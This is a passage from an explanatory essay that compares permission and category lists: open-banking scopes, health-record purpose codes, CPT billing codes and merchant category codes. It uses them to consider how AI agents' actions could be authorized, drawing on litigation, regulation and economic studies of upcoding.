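The UK's list came from a competition inquiry. The Competition and Markets Authority found that large banks faced too little pressure to compete, and its Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017 required the nine largest providers of current accounts to fund a body to write common technical standards. That body, now Open Banking Limited, maintains the permission codes. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require banks to give authorized firms access to payment accounts when customers consent, but they don't prescribe these codes.

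To read Maya's account, an app first sends the bank a consent request with a list of codes and, optionally, an expiry date and a date range for the transactions. `ReadBalances` covers balances. `ReadAccountsBasic` covers the type and currency of an account, and `ReadAccountsDetail` adds identifiers such as the account number. For transactions, the app has to choose a level of detail and a direction, using `ReadTransactionsCredits` for money coming in, `ReadTransactionsDebits` for money going out, or both.

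Australia created its list directly under a statute, the Competition and Consumer Act 2010, to which Parliament added the Consumer Data Right in 2019. The act provides for a Data Standards Chair, who makes binding technical standards with help from the Data Standards Body. The standards define scopes such as `bank:accounts.basic:read` and `bank:transactions:read`. They also prescribe the wording that customers see for each group of data, so Australian banks have less freedom over the consent screen than American hospitals do.

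| What the agent needs | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Type of account, without the balance | `ReadAccountsBasic` | No separate scope; `bank:accounts.basic:read` includes balances |
| Account number | `ReadAccountsDetail` | `bank:accounts.detail:read` |
| Incoming payments only | `ReadTransactionsCredits`, with a code for the level of detail | No separate scope; `bank:transactions:read` covers payments in both directions |
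| Saved payees | `ReadBeneficiariesBasic` or `ReadBeneficiariesDetail` | `bank:payees:read` |

The British and Australian permission lists are both public, shared and backed by law, but they give Maya different choices. If a prospective landlord wants proof of her salary, her agent in London can request her incoming payments without seeing what she spends. In Sydney, it would have to request a permission that also reveals her pharmacy purchases and donations. Australian law requires accredited firms to collect only the data they reasonably need, but in this case the firm has to filter out the excess after the bank has made it available.

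Moving money requires a separate consent in the UK. For variable recurring payments, the customer approves a payee, a maximum for each payment and a maximum total for a period, and the bank rejects any payment outside those limits. An agent could make transfers within those limits without asking about each one. The Competition and Markets Authority requires the nine banks to support these payments only for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. The regulator's definition of sweeping therefore determines which agents can count on access and which need a commercial agreement with the bank.

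The five roles fall to different parties in the three systems.

| Role | US health scopes | UK bank permissions | Australian bank scopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the list | HL7 | Open Banking Limited | Data Standards Chair |
| Assigning | Health providers and their software | Banks, when they fit their data to the standard | Banks, when they fit their data to the standard |
| Setting the rule | The patient, from the app's request | The customer, from the app's request | The customer, from the app's request |
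| Enforcing | The provider's server; ONC oversees certification | The bank; the competition authority polices the order | The bank; the competition regulator and the privacy commissioner police the scheme |
| Changing the list | HL7 ballots, then a decision by ONC | Open Banking Limited, after consulting participants | The Chair, usually after public consultation |

Patients and customers can refuse a permission in all three systems, but they can't split one that is too broad. They have to persuade the list's owner to split it, so the rules for taking part in the owner's decisions matter a great deal.

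### American banking: rules for the rule-writers

The United States tried to regulate those rules directly. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data and authorizes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to set standards for transmitting it. According to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*, the agency decided to recognize private standard-setting bodies that met conditions it published in June 2024, instead of writing a technical standard itself.

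| Criterion | What the body had to show |
|---|---|
| Openness | All interested parties can take part on fair terms, including consumer groups, banks, data companies and the apps that use the data |
| Balance | No single interest dominates decisions at any level, and both large and small firms have meaningful representation |
| Due process and appeals | It publishes its procedures, gives notice and time to object, resolves conflicts impartially and hears procedural appeals |
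| Consensus | Standards need general agreement, though not unanimity, after fair consideration of objections |
| Transparency | Its procedures for taking part and for developing standards are public |

A company that is a bank, owns a budgeting app and also buys data could fill seats meant for three different interests. The CFPB's balance criterion therefore required standard setters to consider who owns each participant and where its main commercial interest lies. But all five criteria concern procedure, so a body could satisfy them and still produce a single category for all transactions if consumer groups lacked the staff to attend technical meetings or didn't notice the problem.

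The Financial Data Exchange, an industry group whose members include banks, data companies and financial apps, applied first. The CFPB recognized it in January 2025 for five years. A bank could then cite its use of the group's standard as evidence that it complied with the October 2024 rule on personal financial data, though recognition did not make the standard compulsory.

That rule also allowed a company to collect, use and keep data only as reasonably necessary for the product the consumer had requested. The company could not treat targeted advertising, cross-selling or selling the data as part of some other product. To get access, it had to certify that it would respect these limits.

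Banks challenged the rule in a Kentucky federal court, which stayed its compliance dates on 29 October 2025, according to the CFPB. The bureau, under new leadership, was already reconsidering the rule. In January 2026 it dropped a plan for a quick interim rule in favour of full public consultation. CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite* (2026) links this change to lobbying by credit unions. The first compliance deadline, 1 April 2026, passed while the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026).

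The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. Its contents were not yet public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the bureau was moving to lift the ban on banks charging other companies for access to data. Experts consulted for Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) expected either the banks or the financial apps to sue, depending on how the bureau handled fees. Following the recognized standard counts as evidence of compliance with the existing rule, but no bank currently has to comply with that rule.

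The reconsideration could also affect who may collect data for a consumer. Dodd-Frank, which Congress wrote in 2010 with people and firms in mind, defines "consumer" to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. In August 2025 the CFPB reopened the question of who counts as a representative. Its answer may determine whether a company that runs AI agents can demand data in Maya's name or has to negotiate with her bank.

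### Who may declare "treatment"

Under the 2024 banking rule, a company would have certified its own purpose. American health networks already release records based on similar declarations, and two large disputes are about what happens when record holders doubt a declaration.

Suppose Maya arrives at an emergency room far from home. The hospital there sends a query through Carequality, a private framework that connects health networks, or through the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), its government-backed counterpart. The query identifies the hospital and the patient and includes a code for its purpose, in this case treatment. Software at Maya's usual hospital finds her record, checks that the query came through a trusted network, reads the code and sends the record back, usually without a person reviewing the request.

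Under HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, a provider may disclose records for treatment without the patient's written authorization. HIPAA defines treatment broadly, as providing, coordinating or managing health care, including consultations and referrals between providers. The networks also require participants to answer treatment queries, but replies for several other purposes are optional. A company that gives "payment" as its purpose may get no reply, so it has a strong incentive to argue that its work counts as treatment.

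Epic, the largest supplier of record software to US hospitals, challenged such declarations in March 2024. It stopped answering queries from some customers of Particle Health, a company that retrieves records through Carequality, and opened a dispute under Carequality's rules. Epic argued that some of these customers were not treating patients. It said one of them, Integritort, was gathering records to help law firms find people who might join class actions.

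Particle replied that its customers supported treatment and that the industry had no standard reference for judging borderline cases. The second point has some merit. For example, a company may analyse records for an insurer and pass the findings to a doctor, who then changes a patient's care. HIPAA's mention of "coordinating" care could plausibly cover this work, although the insurer pays for it and benefits from it.

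In September 2024 Particle sued Epic in a New York federal court, alleging that Epic was using its control of hospital records to keep a rival out of the market for supplying data to insurers. Epic denied this and said it was protecting patients' privacy. A year later the judge dismissed some claims but let the central monopolization claims proceed. At that stage a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling does not settle what Epic intended or whether Particle's customers were treating patients.

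Epic filed its next case in January 2026 with the health care organizations OCHIN, Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial Health. They sued Health Gorilla, a company that connects its clients to both networks, and several of those clients. Epic (2026) claims that the defendants improperly obtained and made money from nearly 300,000 patient records held by organizations that use its software. According to the complaint, the defendants deceptively declared treatment as their purpose and then offered the data to lawyers looking for people with particular diagnoses to represent.

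The complaint also alleges that the companies passed the networks' checks by using fictitious websites, shell companies and sham versions of the identification numbers that the government issues to health providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues*. The plaintiffs also allege that the companies added junk data to patients' records to make it look as if the companies were providing care. If the allegations are true, the companies had worked out which signs of treatment the networks looked for and faked them.

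Health Gorilla (2026) calls the allegations "unfounded and wholly misleading" and describes its role as connecting providers with data they need. It has asked the court to dismiss the suit, calling it "an attack on interoperability" that threatens patient safety, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Health Gorilla urges court to toss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*. The company worries that hospitals may start refusing legitimate queries if each one exposes them, or the network that carried it, to a lawsuit. One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, has agreed to a judgment, according to OCHIN (2026). Parties negotiate such judgments, so this one is weak evidence about the defendants still contesting the case.

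Both networks already have a legally defined shared category, and the disputes are about who checks its use. King & Spalding's *Navigating Recent Developments in the Health Information Technology Sector* explains that companies such as Health Gorilla are responsible for ensuring that their members' requests have a medical purpose. But these companies earn money by connecting members, so they can lose business by checking strictly. Epic doesn't have that reason to be lenient, but according to Particle, it can protect its own products by rejecting a competitor's declarations.

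Automatic replies make weak checks expensive. Suppose each false request has an independent chance $p$ of exposing the company behind it, and the network cuts the company off the first time. The average number of false requests the company makes before then, counting the one that exposes it, is

$$\frac{1}{p}$$

As a hypothetical example, if reviewers examine one request in 1,000 and recognize half of the false ones, $p$ is 0.0005 and it takes an average of 2,000 false requests for them to catch one. If they examine one in 20, the average falls to 40. Reviewers would recognize fewer false requests if a company forged the signs of treatment. A human employee has to spend time on every request, but an agent could send thousands in an afternoon, all with the same purpose code.

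TEFCA now distinguishes treatment in HIPAA's broad sense from a narrower "required treatment", which is tied to care from a licensed provider. Participants must answer requests for required treatment, but not requests that meet only the broader definition. The more precise category helps with honest disagreement, because it gives a data analyst working for an insurer a clearer idea of which code to use, but it does little to stop a company that is willing to invent a clinic.

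To catch that company, a network needs evidence the company can't easily produce by itself. The network could ask for proof of an appointment or have the patient confirm the visit, but an emergency room may have an unconscious patient and no time to wait. Auditors could instead check afterwards whether the supposed provider billed anyone for care. Most American providers have to describe their work in standard billing codes to get paid, so a clinic that requests 10,000 records for treatment and never submits a claim would be suspicious.

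## Medical billing codes: a privately owned list that the law requires

To get paid, an American doctor describes each service with two codes, one for what the doctor did and one for the patient's condition. The insurer's software then checks whether the insurer covers that combination. Medicare has decided claims using a common set of codes since the 1980s, so medical billing has a much longer record of authorization by category than AI agents do.

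The procedure codes come from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which belongs to the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest association of doctors. The diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. The US government publishes its own expanded edition of the ICD for free. The AMA charges for CPT, although federal rules require doctors to use it.

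### One blood test, three decisions

Suppose Maya's 70-year-old father gets a cholesterol test like hers. He has Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, and his claim works like this.

1. The laboratory enters 80061, the CPT code for a standard panel of blood fats.
2. It enters the ICD code for the reason his doctor ordered the test, such as E78.5 for high blood fats.
3. A letter on the form links the procedure to that diagnosis, because one claim may list several of each.
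4. A company that processes claims for Medicare checks the pair against Medicare's rule for cholesterol tests, including how often a patient may have one.
5. The company pays the laboratory, at a rate that has recently been about $13, or refuses.

The decision can change with the diagnosis code alone.

| Diagnosis code | Reason for the test | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| E78.5 | He has high blood fats | Pay, within limits on frequency |
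| Z13.6 | Screening for heart disease | Pay once every five years |
| Z00.00 | Routine check-up, nothing abnormal found | Refuse |

The blood sample and the laboratory's work are the same in all three cases. The procedure code corresponds to an agent's action, and the diagnosis code corresponds to the purpose of that action.

The AMA writes the list of procedures, and doctors and their billing staff assign the codes, so the people seeking payment also classify what was done. Each insurer decides which combinations of codes to pay for, enforces its rules through its claims software, and may check the medical record later. A patient can appeal a refused claim, but an appeal can't add a missing code to the list, because someone has to apply to the AMA for a new one.

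### How the AMA's list became compulsory

The AMA began developing CPT in the 1960s. In 1977 Congress told the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which then ran Medicare, to establish a uniform code for doctors' services. HCFA could have written its own, but in 1983 it agreed to use the AMA's in exchange for a free and irrevocable license. It promised to require CPT in its programs and not to use any other system for doctors' services, though it could cancel the agreement on ninety days' notice.

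HIPAA, the 1996 law behind the medical privacy rules, also called for standard codes in electronic claims. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chose CPT and a supplementary government list, which extended the requirement to private insurers. Tuten (2026) notes in *CMS Considers Sweeping Changes to CPT® Coding System* that HIPAA doesn't name CPT. HHS made that choice by regulation, so it could choose another list without Congress changing the law.

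Practice Management Information Corporation, a publisher of medical books, challenged the arrangement after the AMA refused it a volume discount. It argued that CPT had entered the public domain when the government required its use, and that the AMA had misused its copyright by getting HCFA to promise to use nothing else. In *Practice Management Information Corporation v. The American Medical Association* (Browning, 1997), the Ninth Circuit rejected the first argument and accepted the second.

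The first argument relied on an old Supreme Court decision that nobody can hold copyright in a judge's opinion. The court saw that rule as resting on two reasons, that the public already pays judges to write opinions and that citizens must be free to read the law that binds them. It found that neither reason invalidated the AMA's copyright. The AMA needed income from CPT to keep producing it, and other private bodies whose standards had become law might stop writing them if they lost their copyrights too.

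The court found no evidence that anyone who wanted to use CPT had trouble getting it. The publisher's complaint was about selling copies, not about access. If the AMA withheld the list, HCFA could end the agreement, or a court could order the AMA to license it at a reasonable price.

The AMA lost on exclusivity because its license required the government to promise not to use competing lists, which gave the AMA an unfair advantage over the owners of those lists. The court did not object to the government using only CPT, as long as it remained free to switch to another list. The AMA kept its copyright but could not enforce it while the misuse continued.

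The ruling protected the government's right to drop CPT, but doing so has become much harder since 1983. Insurers have built contracts, claims software and decades of records around it, and ninety days would not be enough to replace them all.

Courts have also become less protective of private standards. In 2002 the Fifth Circuit let a man post building codes that two Texas towns had enacted, although it distinguished those codes from CPT. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that a nonprofit could post technical standards that federal rules incorporated. PatientRightsAdvocate.org sued the AMA in August 2026, arguing that codes the law requires people to use should be free (Parduhn, 2026, *Health advocacy group sues AMA to make billing codes public*). Its case concerns public access more directly than the 1997 publisher's did, so it may fare better.

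### Who can create a code

The CPT Editorial Panel decides which codes to add, revise or delete. The AMA's board appoints its 21 members. Most are doctors nominated by medical specialty societies. Others come from insurers, hospitals, the agency that runs Medicare, and health professions such as physical therapy.

Anyone may apply for a new code. Specialty advisers comment first, and then the panel debates the application at one of its three meetings a year. A permanent code, known as Category I, has to meet these tests:

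- Any drug or device it needs has federal approval, where the law requires approval.
- Many practitioners across the United States perform the service.
- They perform it about as often as its intended use would suggest.
- It fits current medical practice.
- Published research shows that it works.

These rules could keep a new treatment from getting a permanent code. The code requires wide use, but few doctors may offer the treatment until insurers pay for it, and insurers often won't pay without a permanent code. The panel partly addresses this with temporary Category III codes, which let doctors report a new service and researchers count its use. Insurers don't have to pay for a service with a temporary code, and the code normally expires after five years unless the panel extends it or makes it permanent.

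The list changes quickly for one that so many organizations share. According to the AMA, the 2026 edition had 288 new codes, 46 revisions and 84 deletions. The panel added another 299 codes for 2027 (Twenter, 2026, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*).

The AMA also influences what doctors earn from each code. A second committee, which it runs with the specialty societies, recommends values for the work and expense each service involves. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), HCFA's successor, makes the final decision but usually agrees. In July 2026, CMS proposed to accept 88 percent of the committee's recommendations for new, revised and possibly misvalued codes, according to the AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026).

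### What a classification makes visible

In *Sorting Things Out*, the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star (1999) studied the ICD and other classifications to see whose concerns their categories reflected. They argue that every category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They think better drafting can't avoid this, because nobody can decide which differences matter without a point of view. They ask designers to keep these choices visible and open to revision.

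The ICD's codes for accidents illustrate their argument. The tenth international edition has 20 main categories for falls, with separate ones for falls from wheelchairs, playground equipment and scaffolding, but only one for contact with venomous snakes and lizards. A health ministry that relies on these categories can count falls from chairs but can't tell which snakes are biting farmers. Doctors often need to know the kind of snake to choose an antivenom.

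The American edition divides snake venom further, with separate codes for rattlesnakes, coral snakes, cobras and the Australian taipan, but it groups all other African and Asian snakes together. This is sensible enough for American hospitals but would be a poor list for a clinic in rural India, and adding more codes for North American snakes would not improve it.

The same thing can happen in a list for agents. If email companies write the categories, they may distinguish carefully between kinds of access to a mailbox but overlook the person whose medical details are in one of the messages.

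### Codes for work done by software

Since 2022, an appendix to CPT has divided medical AI into three classes, based on what the software does and what it leaves to the doctor.

| Class | What the software does | What the doctor does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects something that may matter, without analyzing it | Interprets it and writes the report | Marking suspicious areas on a mammogram |
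| Augmentative | Analyzes or measures data in a clinically useful way | Interprets the result and writes the report | Estimating blood flow in heart arteries from a CT scan |
| Autonomous | Interprets the data and reaches its own conclusion | Nothing at that stage | Checking eye photographs for damage from diabetes |

CPT further divides autonomous software by what happens after it reaches a conclusion. Level I software offers options that a doctor has to act on. Level II software begins to act but gives the doctor an alert or a chance to override it. Level III software begins treatment, and a doctor who disagrees has to step in. An agent's permissions could use much the same distinctions. Maya could send the agent's drafts herself, get a chance to cancel them, or find out after they are sent. But CPT's levels describe a whole product, and Maya might want level I for messages to clients and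 level III for messages to her sister.

The classes have no prices of their own, but they affect payment because Medicare builds a doctor's fee from the resources a service uses. Leaving out regional adjustments, the fee is

$$F = (W + E + M) \times C$$

where $W$ is the doctor's work, $E$ the practice's expenses, $M$ the cost of malpractice insurance and $C$ a dollar amount, which CMS proposed to set at $32.84 for most doctors in 2027. In an invented example, a service with $W = 1.5$, $E = 1.0$ and $M = 0.1$ pays about $85. If autonomous software replaces all of the doctor's work and the other costs stay the same, $W$ falls to zero and the fee to about $36.

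This is reasonable if software makes the service cheaper. But Medicare designed the formula around people, rooms and equipment, and the formula has no obvious way to account for a developer that charges per analysis. Medicare has paid around $40 for the autonomous eye test and around $1,000 for the augmentative heart analysis, so the class alone is a poor predictor of the payment.

In July 2026 CMS proposed to treat some algorithms as "Software as a Medical Service". It identified ten codes for analyses of laboratory data from their CPT descriptions. If a description mentioned a computer analysis but no laboratory method, CMS proposed to remove the code from the national laboratory price list and let its regional contractors set the price. The panel's wording could therefore affect what a company earns, even if the panel never considered price.

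Twenter counts ten new codes for AI in the 2027 edition. The panel set up a Digital Medicine Coding Committee in 2024 to help with such codes. According to an AMA page copied in Bruce Document Blog's *AMA CMAA 9-2025* (2025), the committee gives advice and the panel has "sole authority" over codes.

### When a category carries money

The people who assign billing codes gain from some choices more than others, and two economic studies measured how they respond.

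The first concerns hospitals. Medicare pays a fixed amount for each stay according to the patient's diagnosis-related group, which software assigns mainly from the ICD codes. Many groups came in pairs. Until 1988, a patient with an irregular heartbeat, for example, belonged in the better-paid group if he was over 69 or had a complicating condition, and otherwise in the lower-paid one. Medicare then dropped the age test and recalculated the payments. The gap between the payments in a pair grew much more for some diagnoses than for others.

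Leemore Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used this reform to separate the effect of money from the effect of illness. The reform changed the price of 43 percent of Medicare admissions, but it did not change the correct group for patients under 70, whose group had always depended on complications. If hospitals reported more complications in these patients specifically where the price gap had grown most, money was the likely reason.

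Dafny found this pattern, and it was strongest at for-profit hospitals. Hospitals mostly changed the codes, and she found little sign that they admitted more patients with the diagnoses that had become more profitable or treated them more intensively. Some of the extra complications were probably real ones that staff had not bothered to record before, so the increase doesn't measure fraud. The increase still cost Medicare money without a matching change in care.

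The second study is about Medicare Advantage, in which the government makes monthly payments to private insurers to cover Medicare patients. The payment rises with a patient's risk score, which depends on the diagnoses the insurer reports. Traditional Medicare pays most doctors for procedures, so they have less reason to record every diagnosis.

Simply comparing scores in the two programs would be misleading, because sicker people might prefer one of them. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, got around this by comparing whole counties over time. Suppose that everyone's score would be higher by $\delta$ in a private plan. If a share $m$ of the county's Medicare patients have private plans, the county's average reported score is

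$$R = \bar{S} + \delta m$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average score if everyone were in traditional Medicare. People who switch programs stay in the county, so their switching doesn't change $\bar{S}$. If the private share rises from 20 to 30 percent and the average score rises from 1.02 to 1.03, then $\delta$ is 0.10, whoever switched.

Geruso and Layton estimated that private plans raised scores by 6 to 16 percent, enough to cost the government billions of dollars a year. The increase was larger where insurers and doctors had closer business ties, which suggests that insurers need doctors' cooperation to record more diagnoses. The estimate is valid only if a county's health doesn't happen to worsen as private enrollment grows. It also can't show how much of the gap comes from private plans reporting too much rather than traditional Medicare recording too little. Congress requires Medicare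 to reduce private plans' scores by at least 5.9 percent to compensate, just below the low end of Geruso and Layton's range.

The earlier calculation about Maya's mail assumed that each message kept its correct label when the rules changed, which is why a finer list could never raise her lowest possible loss. In Medicare, the labels given to acts changed after the prices did. When one category pays more than its neighbor, whoever assigns the labels has a reason to move acts into it, and a finer list has more boundaries where this can happen.

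A company that describes its own tool to agents has a similar incentive. If users usually allow "read" and block "share", a developer whose tool does some of both will prefer to label it "read". Nobody has measured this as carefully as Dafny measured hospital coding, and developers who mislabel tools may lose customers. Still, relying on their labels without checking them would be unwise.

### The federal challenge to the AMA

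Senator Bill Cassidy, then chairman of the Senate health committee, wrote to the AMA on 6 October 2025 to ask about its codes, prices and revenue. He accused it of "abusing" the system by charging "exorbitant fees", Fierce Healthcare reported. The AMA (2025) replied later that month, defending CPT as essential to accurate billing and to communication throughout health care. Cassidy found the reply inadequate, and his follow-up letter, published by the Senate HELP Committee, asked for five years of prices and sales revenue and for details of how people are nominated to the panel.

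The House oversight committee wrote to CMS in April 2026 about the codes' complexity and how easily people could abuse them. On 14 July, CMS asked the public whether to replace CPT, change who governs it or pay doctors using another system. It raised the option of using the ICD's procedure codes, which CMS maintains and hospitals already use for inpatient care. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, promoted the inquiry in a video and called CPT a monopoly that favors special interests, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). By the end of August, the proposed fee schedule that contained the inquiry had received more than 19,000 comments.

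CMS issued the final fee schedule on 4 November 2026. Its request for comments did not commit it to any change, and the HIPAA rule that requires CPT remains in force.

The AMA's best argument is that doctors know which differences between treatments matter, as in its new maternity codes. Under the old structure, one code could cover prenatal visits, delivery and care afterwards, so a claim did not show how many visits a woman had. The AMA says the more detailed 2027 codes will help researchers understand why mothers die. CMS has asked whether it should keep the old bundled structure by using its own codes, but the AMA thinks this would cause confusion.

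Expertise also costs money, and the AMA says license fees pay for the list's upkeep. The AMA describes the CPT Editorial Panel as independent and its process as open. More than 1,100 people typically register for a meeting, and any of them may ask to comment or testify, according to the AMA's *Transparency and feedback channels in the CPT Editorial Panel process*. In *CPT Editorial Panel process transparency*, the AMA promised to release full minutes, starting with the September 2026 meeting. But people who testify don't vote, and a patient group may find it hard to follow hundreds of technical changes a year.

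Critics object both to the fees and to the AMA's influence over doctors' pay. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that Kennedy put the fees at more than $300 million for the previous year. Americans spend roughly a trillion dollars a year on doctors and clinics, so the fees are about 0.03 percent of that. They may be unfair, particularly to a small company or a patient who needs the list, but they account for little of the cost of American health care.

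The AMA's influence over pay matters more. It represents doctors, and it helps decide which of their services have separate codes and how much Medicare should pay for them. The government's own Medicare advisers have long objected to this conflict of interest. *Trump officials seek public input to overhaul Medicare payment system* (Diamond and Rowland, 2026) reports the related criticism that Medicare's payment system rewards surgery and other costly procedures over prevention. CMS could reduce the conflict by getting independent estimates of doctors' work, even if the AMA continued to write the codes. Making CPT free would not change the AMA's influence over pay.

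Turquoise Health's *Public comment* argues that any code set should have an open license, whoever owns it. That would remove the fees, but someone would have to fund the work. The government could fund it for a tiny fraction of what it spends on Medicare. This weakens the court's 1997 argument that the AMA needs its copyright as an incentive, at least for a list that every doctor has to use.

Government ownership would bring a different conflict, because CMS pays the bills and could write new codes to avoid a legal limit on payment cuts. It can already create its own "G codes" in the supplementary list, and the American Urological Association's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary* describes the latest ones as a possible move away from CPT. One proposal would bundle the CPT codes for monitoring patients remotely into four new G codes. By law, CMS can cut the value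 of an existing code by no more than 19 percent a year, but this limit doesn't apply to new codes. Halving a $50 payment would take four years under the old code but could happen at once under a new one. CMS thinks it may be overpaying for this monitoring, and it may be right.

### Payment after the act, permission before it

Medical billing most resembles agent permissions in how it divides power. The AMA writes the codes but can't order Medicare to pay for a treatment, and Medicare can't easily pay for a treatment that has no code. Doctors can't change the codes or Medicare's payment rules, but they can choose which code to use. Power would be divided the same way if a standards body wrote the categories for agents, Maya set her rules, and a tool's developer labeled the tool.

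Unlike an agent's request for authorization, the claim for the cholesterol test reaches Medicare after the work is done. If Medicare pays by mistake, it can ask for the money back, and federal law allows triple damages for knowingly false claims. Auditors can compare the code with the patient's record months later. None of this would help Maya much if her agent sent a client's contract to a competitor. She needs the correct category before the message is sent, when there is less evidence about what the act will turn out to be.

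Prior authorization is the main exception in health care. For some expensive treatments, the doctor has to send the procedure and diagnosis codes to the insurer and get approval first. The codes then work much as an agent's permissions would. But checking first can make a patient wait days for a treatment that the insurer eventually approves. An agent's user might wait only seconds each time, but for far more requests.

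CPT also relies on specialists, which a personal permission system can't do. Clinics employ trained coders to choose among CPT's more than 11,000 codes. Software could choose codes for Maya and show her a few broad groups, but she would then depend on whoever designed the groups.

The panel's temporary codes would transfer more easily to an agent standard. The standard could give a new kind of act a provisional category with an expiry date, so that services could record how often the act occurs before anyone decides whether to allow it by default. Without a provisional category, services would have to wait for a permanent one or put the act under an existing category that doesn't fit.

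Card payments resemble agent permissions more closely in timing, because a bank can use a merchant's category code to refuse a purchase before any money moves.

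## Merchant category codes: whom an agent may pay

Every business that accepts cards has a merchant category code, a four-digit number that identifies its type of business. A dentist's code is 8021, for example, and an antique shop's is 5932 (Straight Arrow News). The codes come from ISO 18245, a standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards bodies. Card networks publish the codes in their own manuals, along with extra rules and some codes of their own. Visa (2025), for instance, added code 3169 for one airline, Riyadh Air.

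Card networks use the codes to work out customer rewards and some fees, and to help prevent fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). Card issuers also use them to control which businesses a card may pay, and some now do this for AI agents.

### How a bank checks the code

Suppose Maya's agent orders printer paper from a stationer's website with her firm's card. The stationer's payment processor, the bank or company that handles its card sales, sends a message through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The message includes the amount, the stationer's name and its category code, but usually not a list of the goods. The issuing bank, or a company that manages the card for it, checks the message against the card's rules and approves or declines the payment within seconds. If the firm has blocked the stationer's code, the payment is declined.

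The processor chose that code when it opened the stationer's account. As Lieb explained in *Credit card gun sales are the new policy flight* (2024), ISO sets the list, the networks distribute it, and banks assign codes to the businesses whose accounts they handle. A shop with several lines of business gets the code for the line with the highest sales, according to Bank of America's *MCC 5723 Guns and Ammunition* (2025). Visa can order a correction if it finds the data wrong or confusing.

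A shop normally has the same code for everything it sells, whereas a doctor's office picks billing codes for each treatment. The shop's code therefore categorizes the recipient and is only a rough guide to the action. Even the recipient can be unclear, because Visa's rules let an online marketplace that handles payments for its sellers put only its own name on the transaction, even if a customer buys from several sellers at once. Maya's firm could block that marketplace, but it couldn't use the name on the payment to block one seller.

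### Cards for agents

Ramp, an American company that provides payment cards to businesses, issues agent cards for one-time purchases. These cards can't pay merchants with any of the 13 category codes listed in Ramp's *Limits & restrictions*.

| Kind of business | Blocked codes |
|---|---|
| Medicine and tobacco | 5122 (drugs and druggists' sundries), 5912 (drug stores and pharmacies), 5993 (cigar stores) |
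| Finance | 6012 (merchandise and services from financial institutions), 6051 (quasi-cash), 6211 (securities brokers) |
| Telemarketing and subscriptions | 5966 (outbound calls), 5967 (inbound calls), 5968 (subscriptions) |
| Online services and games | 4816 (computer network and information services), 5816 (digital games) |
| Dating and gambling | 7273 (dating services), 7995 (betting, lotteries and casinos) |

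Ramp doesn't give reasons for this list. Since long before agents existed, card networks have applied extra checks to many of the same kinds of online seller, including pharmacies, tobacco shops and casinos. Ramp's main worry is therefore probably fraud and illegal sales, which also worried the networks.

If Maya's agent finds the cheapest printer paper at a pharmacy, her card is declined because the pharmacy's code, 5912, is blocked. The agent can still buy painkillers at a supermarket, because code 5411 isn't blocked. The block is therefore a poor way to stop agents buying medicine. It makes more sense as a way to avoid a type of seller with a lot of fraud, though Maya then has to buy her paper elsewhere. Splitting the pharmacy category wouldn't help her, because the same pharmacy sells both paper and medicine and the bank doesn't know which is in the basket.

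Several parties share control over this purchase. ISO wrote the category, the pharmacy's processor assigned it, and Ramp set the rule and can enforce it when the payment message arrives. Maya's firm decides whether to issue agent cards. Ramp tells customers to contact its support staff if a block interferes with real work, but a customer who wants a new category would have to ask a network or ISO.

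### Mandates: naming the shop instead of the category

A category code doesn't record what the user asked for. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) give the example of a buyer who tells an agent to get the latest book on some topic at the best price, without naming a shop, a title or an amount. They recommend keeping the agent's flexible reasoning separate from the fixed rules that approve a payment. They list mandates, which state in advance what the agent may buy, as one emerging way to do this.

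Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, uses signed mandates. If Maya is present for the purchase, she approves the exact basket and price. Otherwise, she can sign an intent mandate beforehand that lists the merchants and products she allows, sets an expiry time, and describes in plain language what she wants.

The same month, the payments company Stripe introduced tokens that let an agent pay one seller up to a maximum amount before a deadline. Visa and Mastercard had announced agent programs that April. These give the agent a token in place of the card number, and the cardholder can limit how the token is used.

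Naming the shop is more precise than naming its category. Maya could let her agent buy paper from one pharmacy and nothing from any other. But she has to know the shop in advance, and a shopping agent is useful largely because it can find shops she doesn't know. For those, she needs either a broad mandate or some kind of category.

These schemes handle amounts most easily, because 40 dollars means the same to every bank. Purpose is harder to handle. Maya can write that the paper is for a client's report, and her words may help settle a dispute later, but banks have no shared list of purposes to check them against.

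### How gun shops got a code

Until 2022, gun shops had no code of their own. Processors classified some as sporting goods stores and others as miscellaneous or specialty shops. In 2021 Amalgamated Bank, a New York bank with ties to progressive causes, asked ISO to create a code for shops that sell guns and ammunition, but ISO refused at first.

The bank tried again with the help of gun-control groups and public investors. New York City pension funds filed shareholder proposals with Mastercard and American Express, as Braun reported in *Credit card code that would let financial institutions flag unusually large gun* (2022). California's teachers' pension fund wrote to both companies and to Visa. ISO approved the new code, 5723, on 9 September 2022. People in the industry had objected, according to *MCC Update* (2023), an article by NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association.

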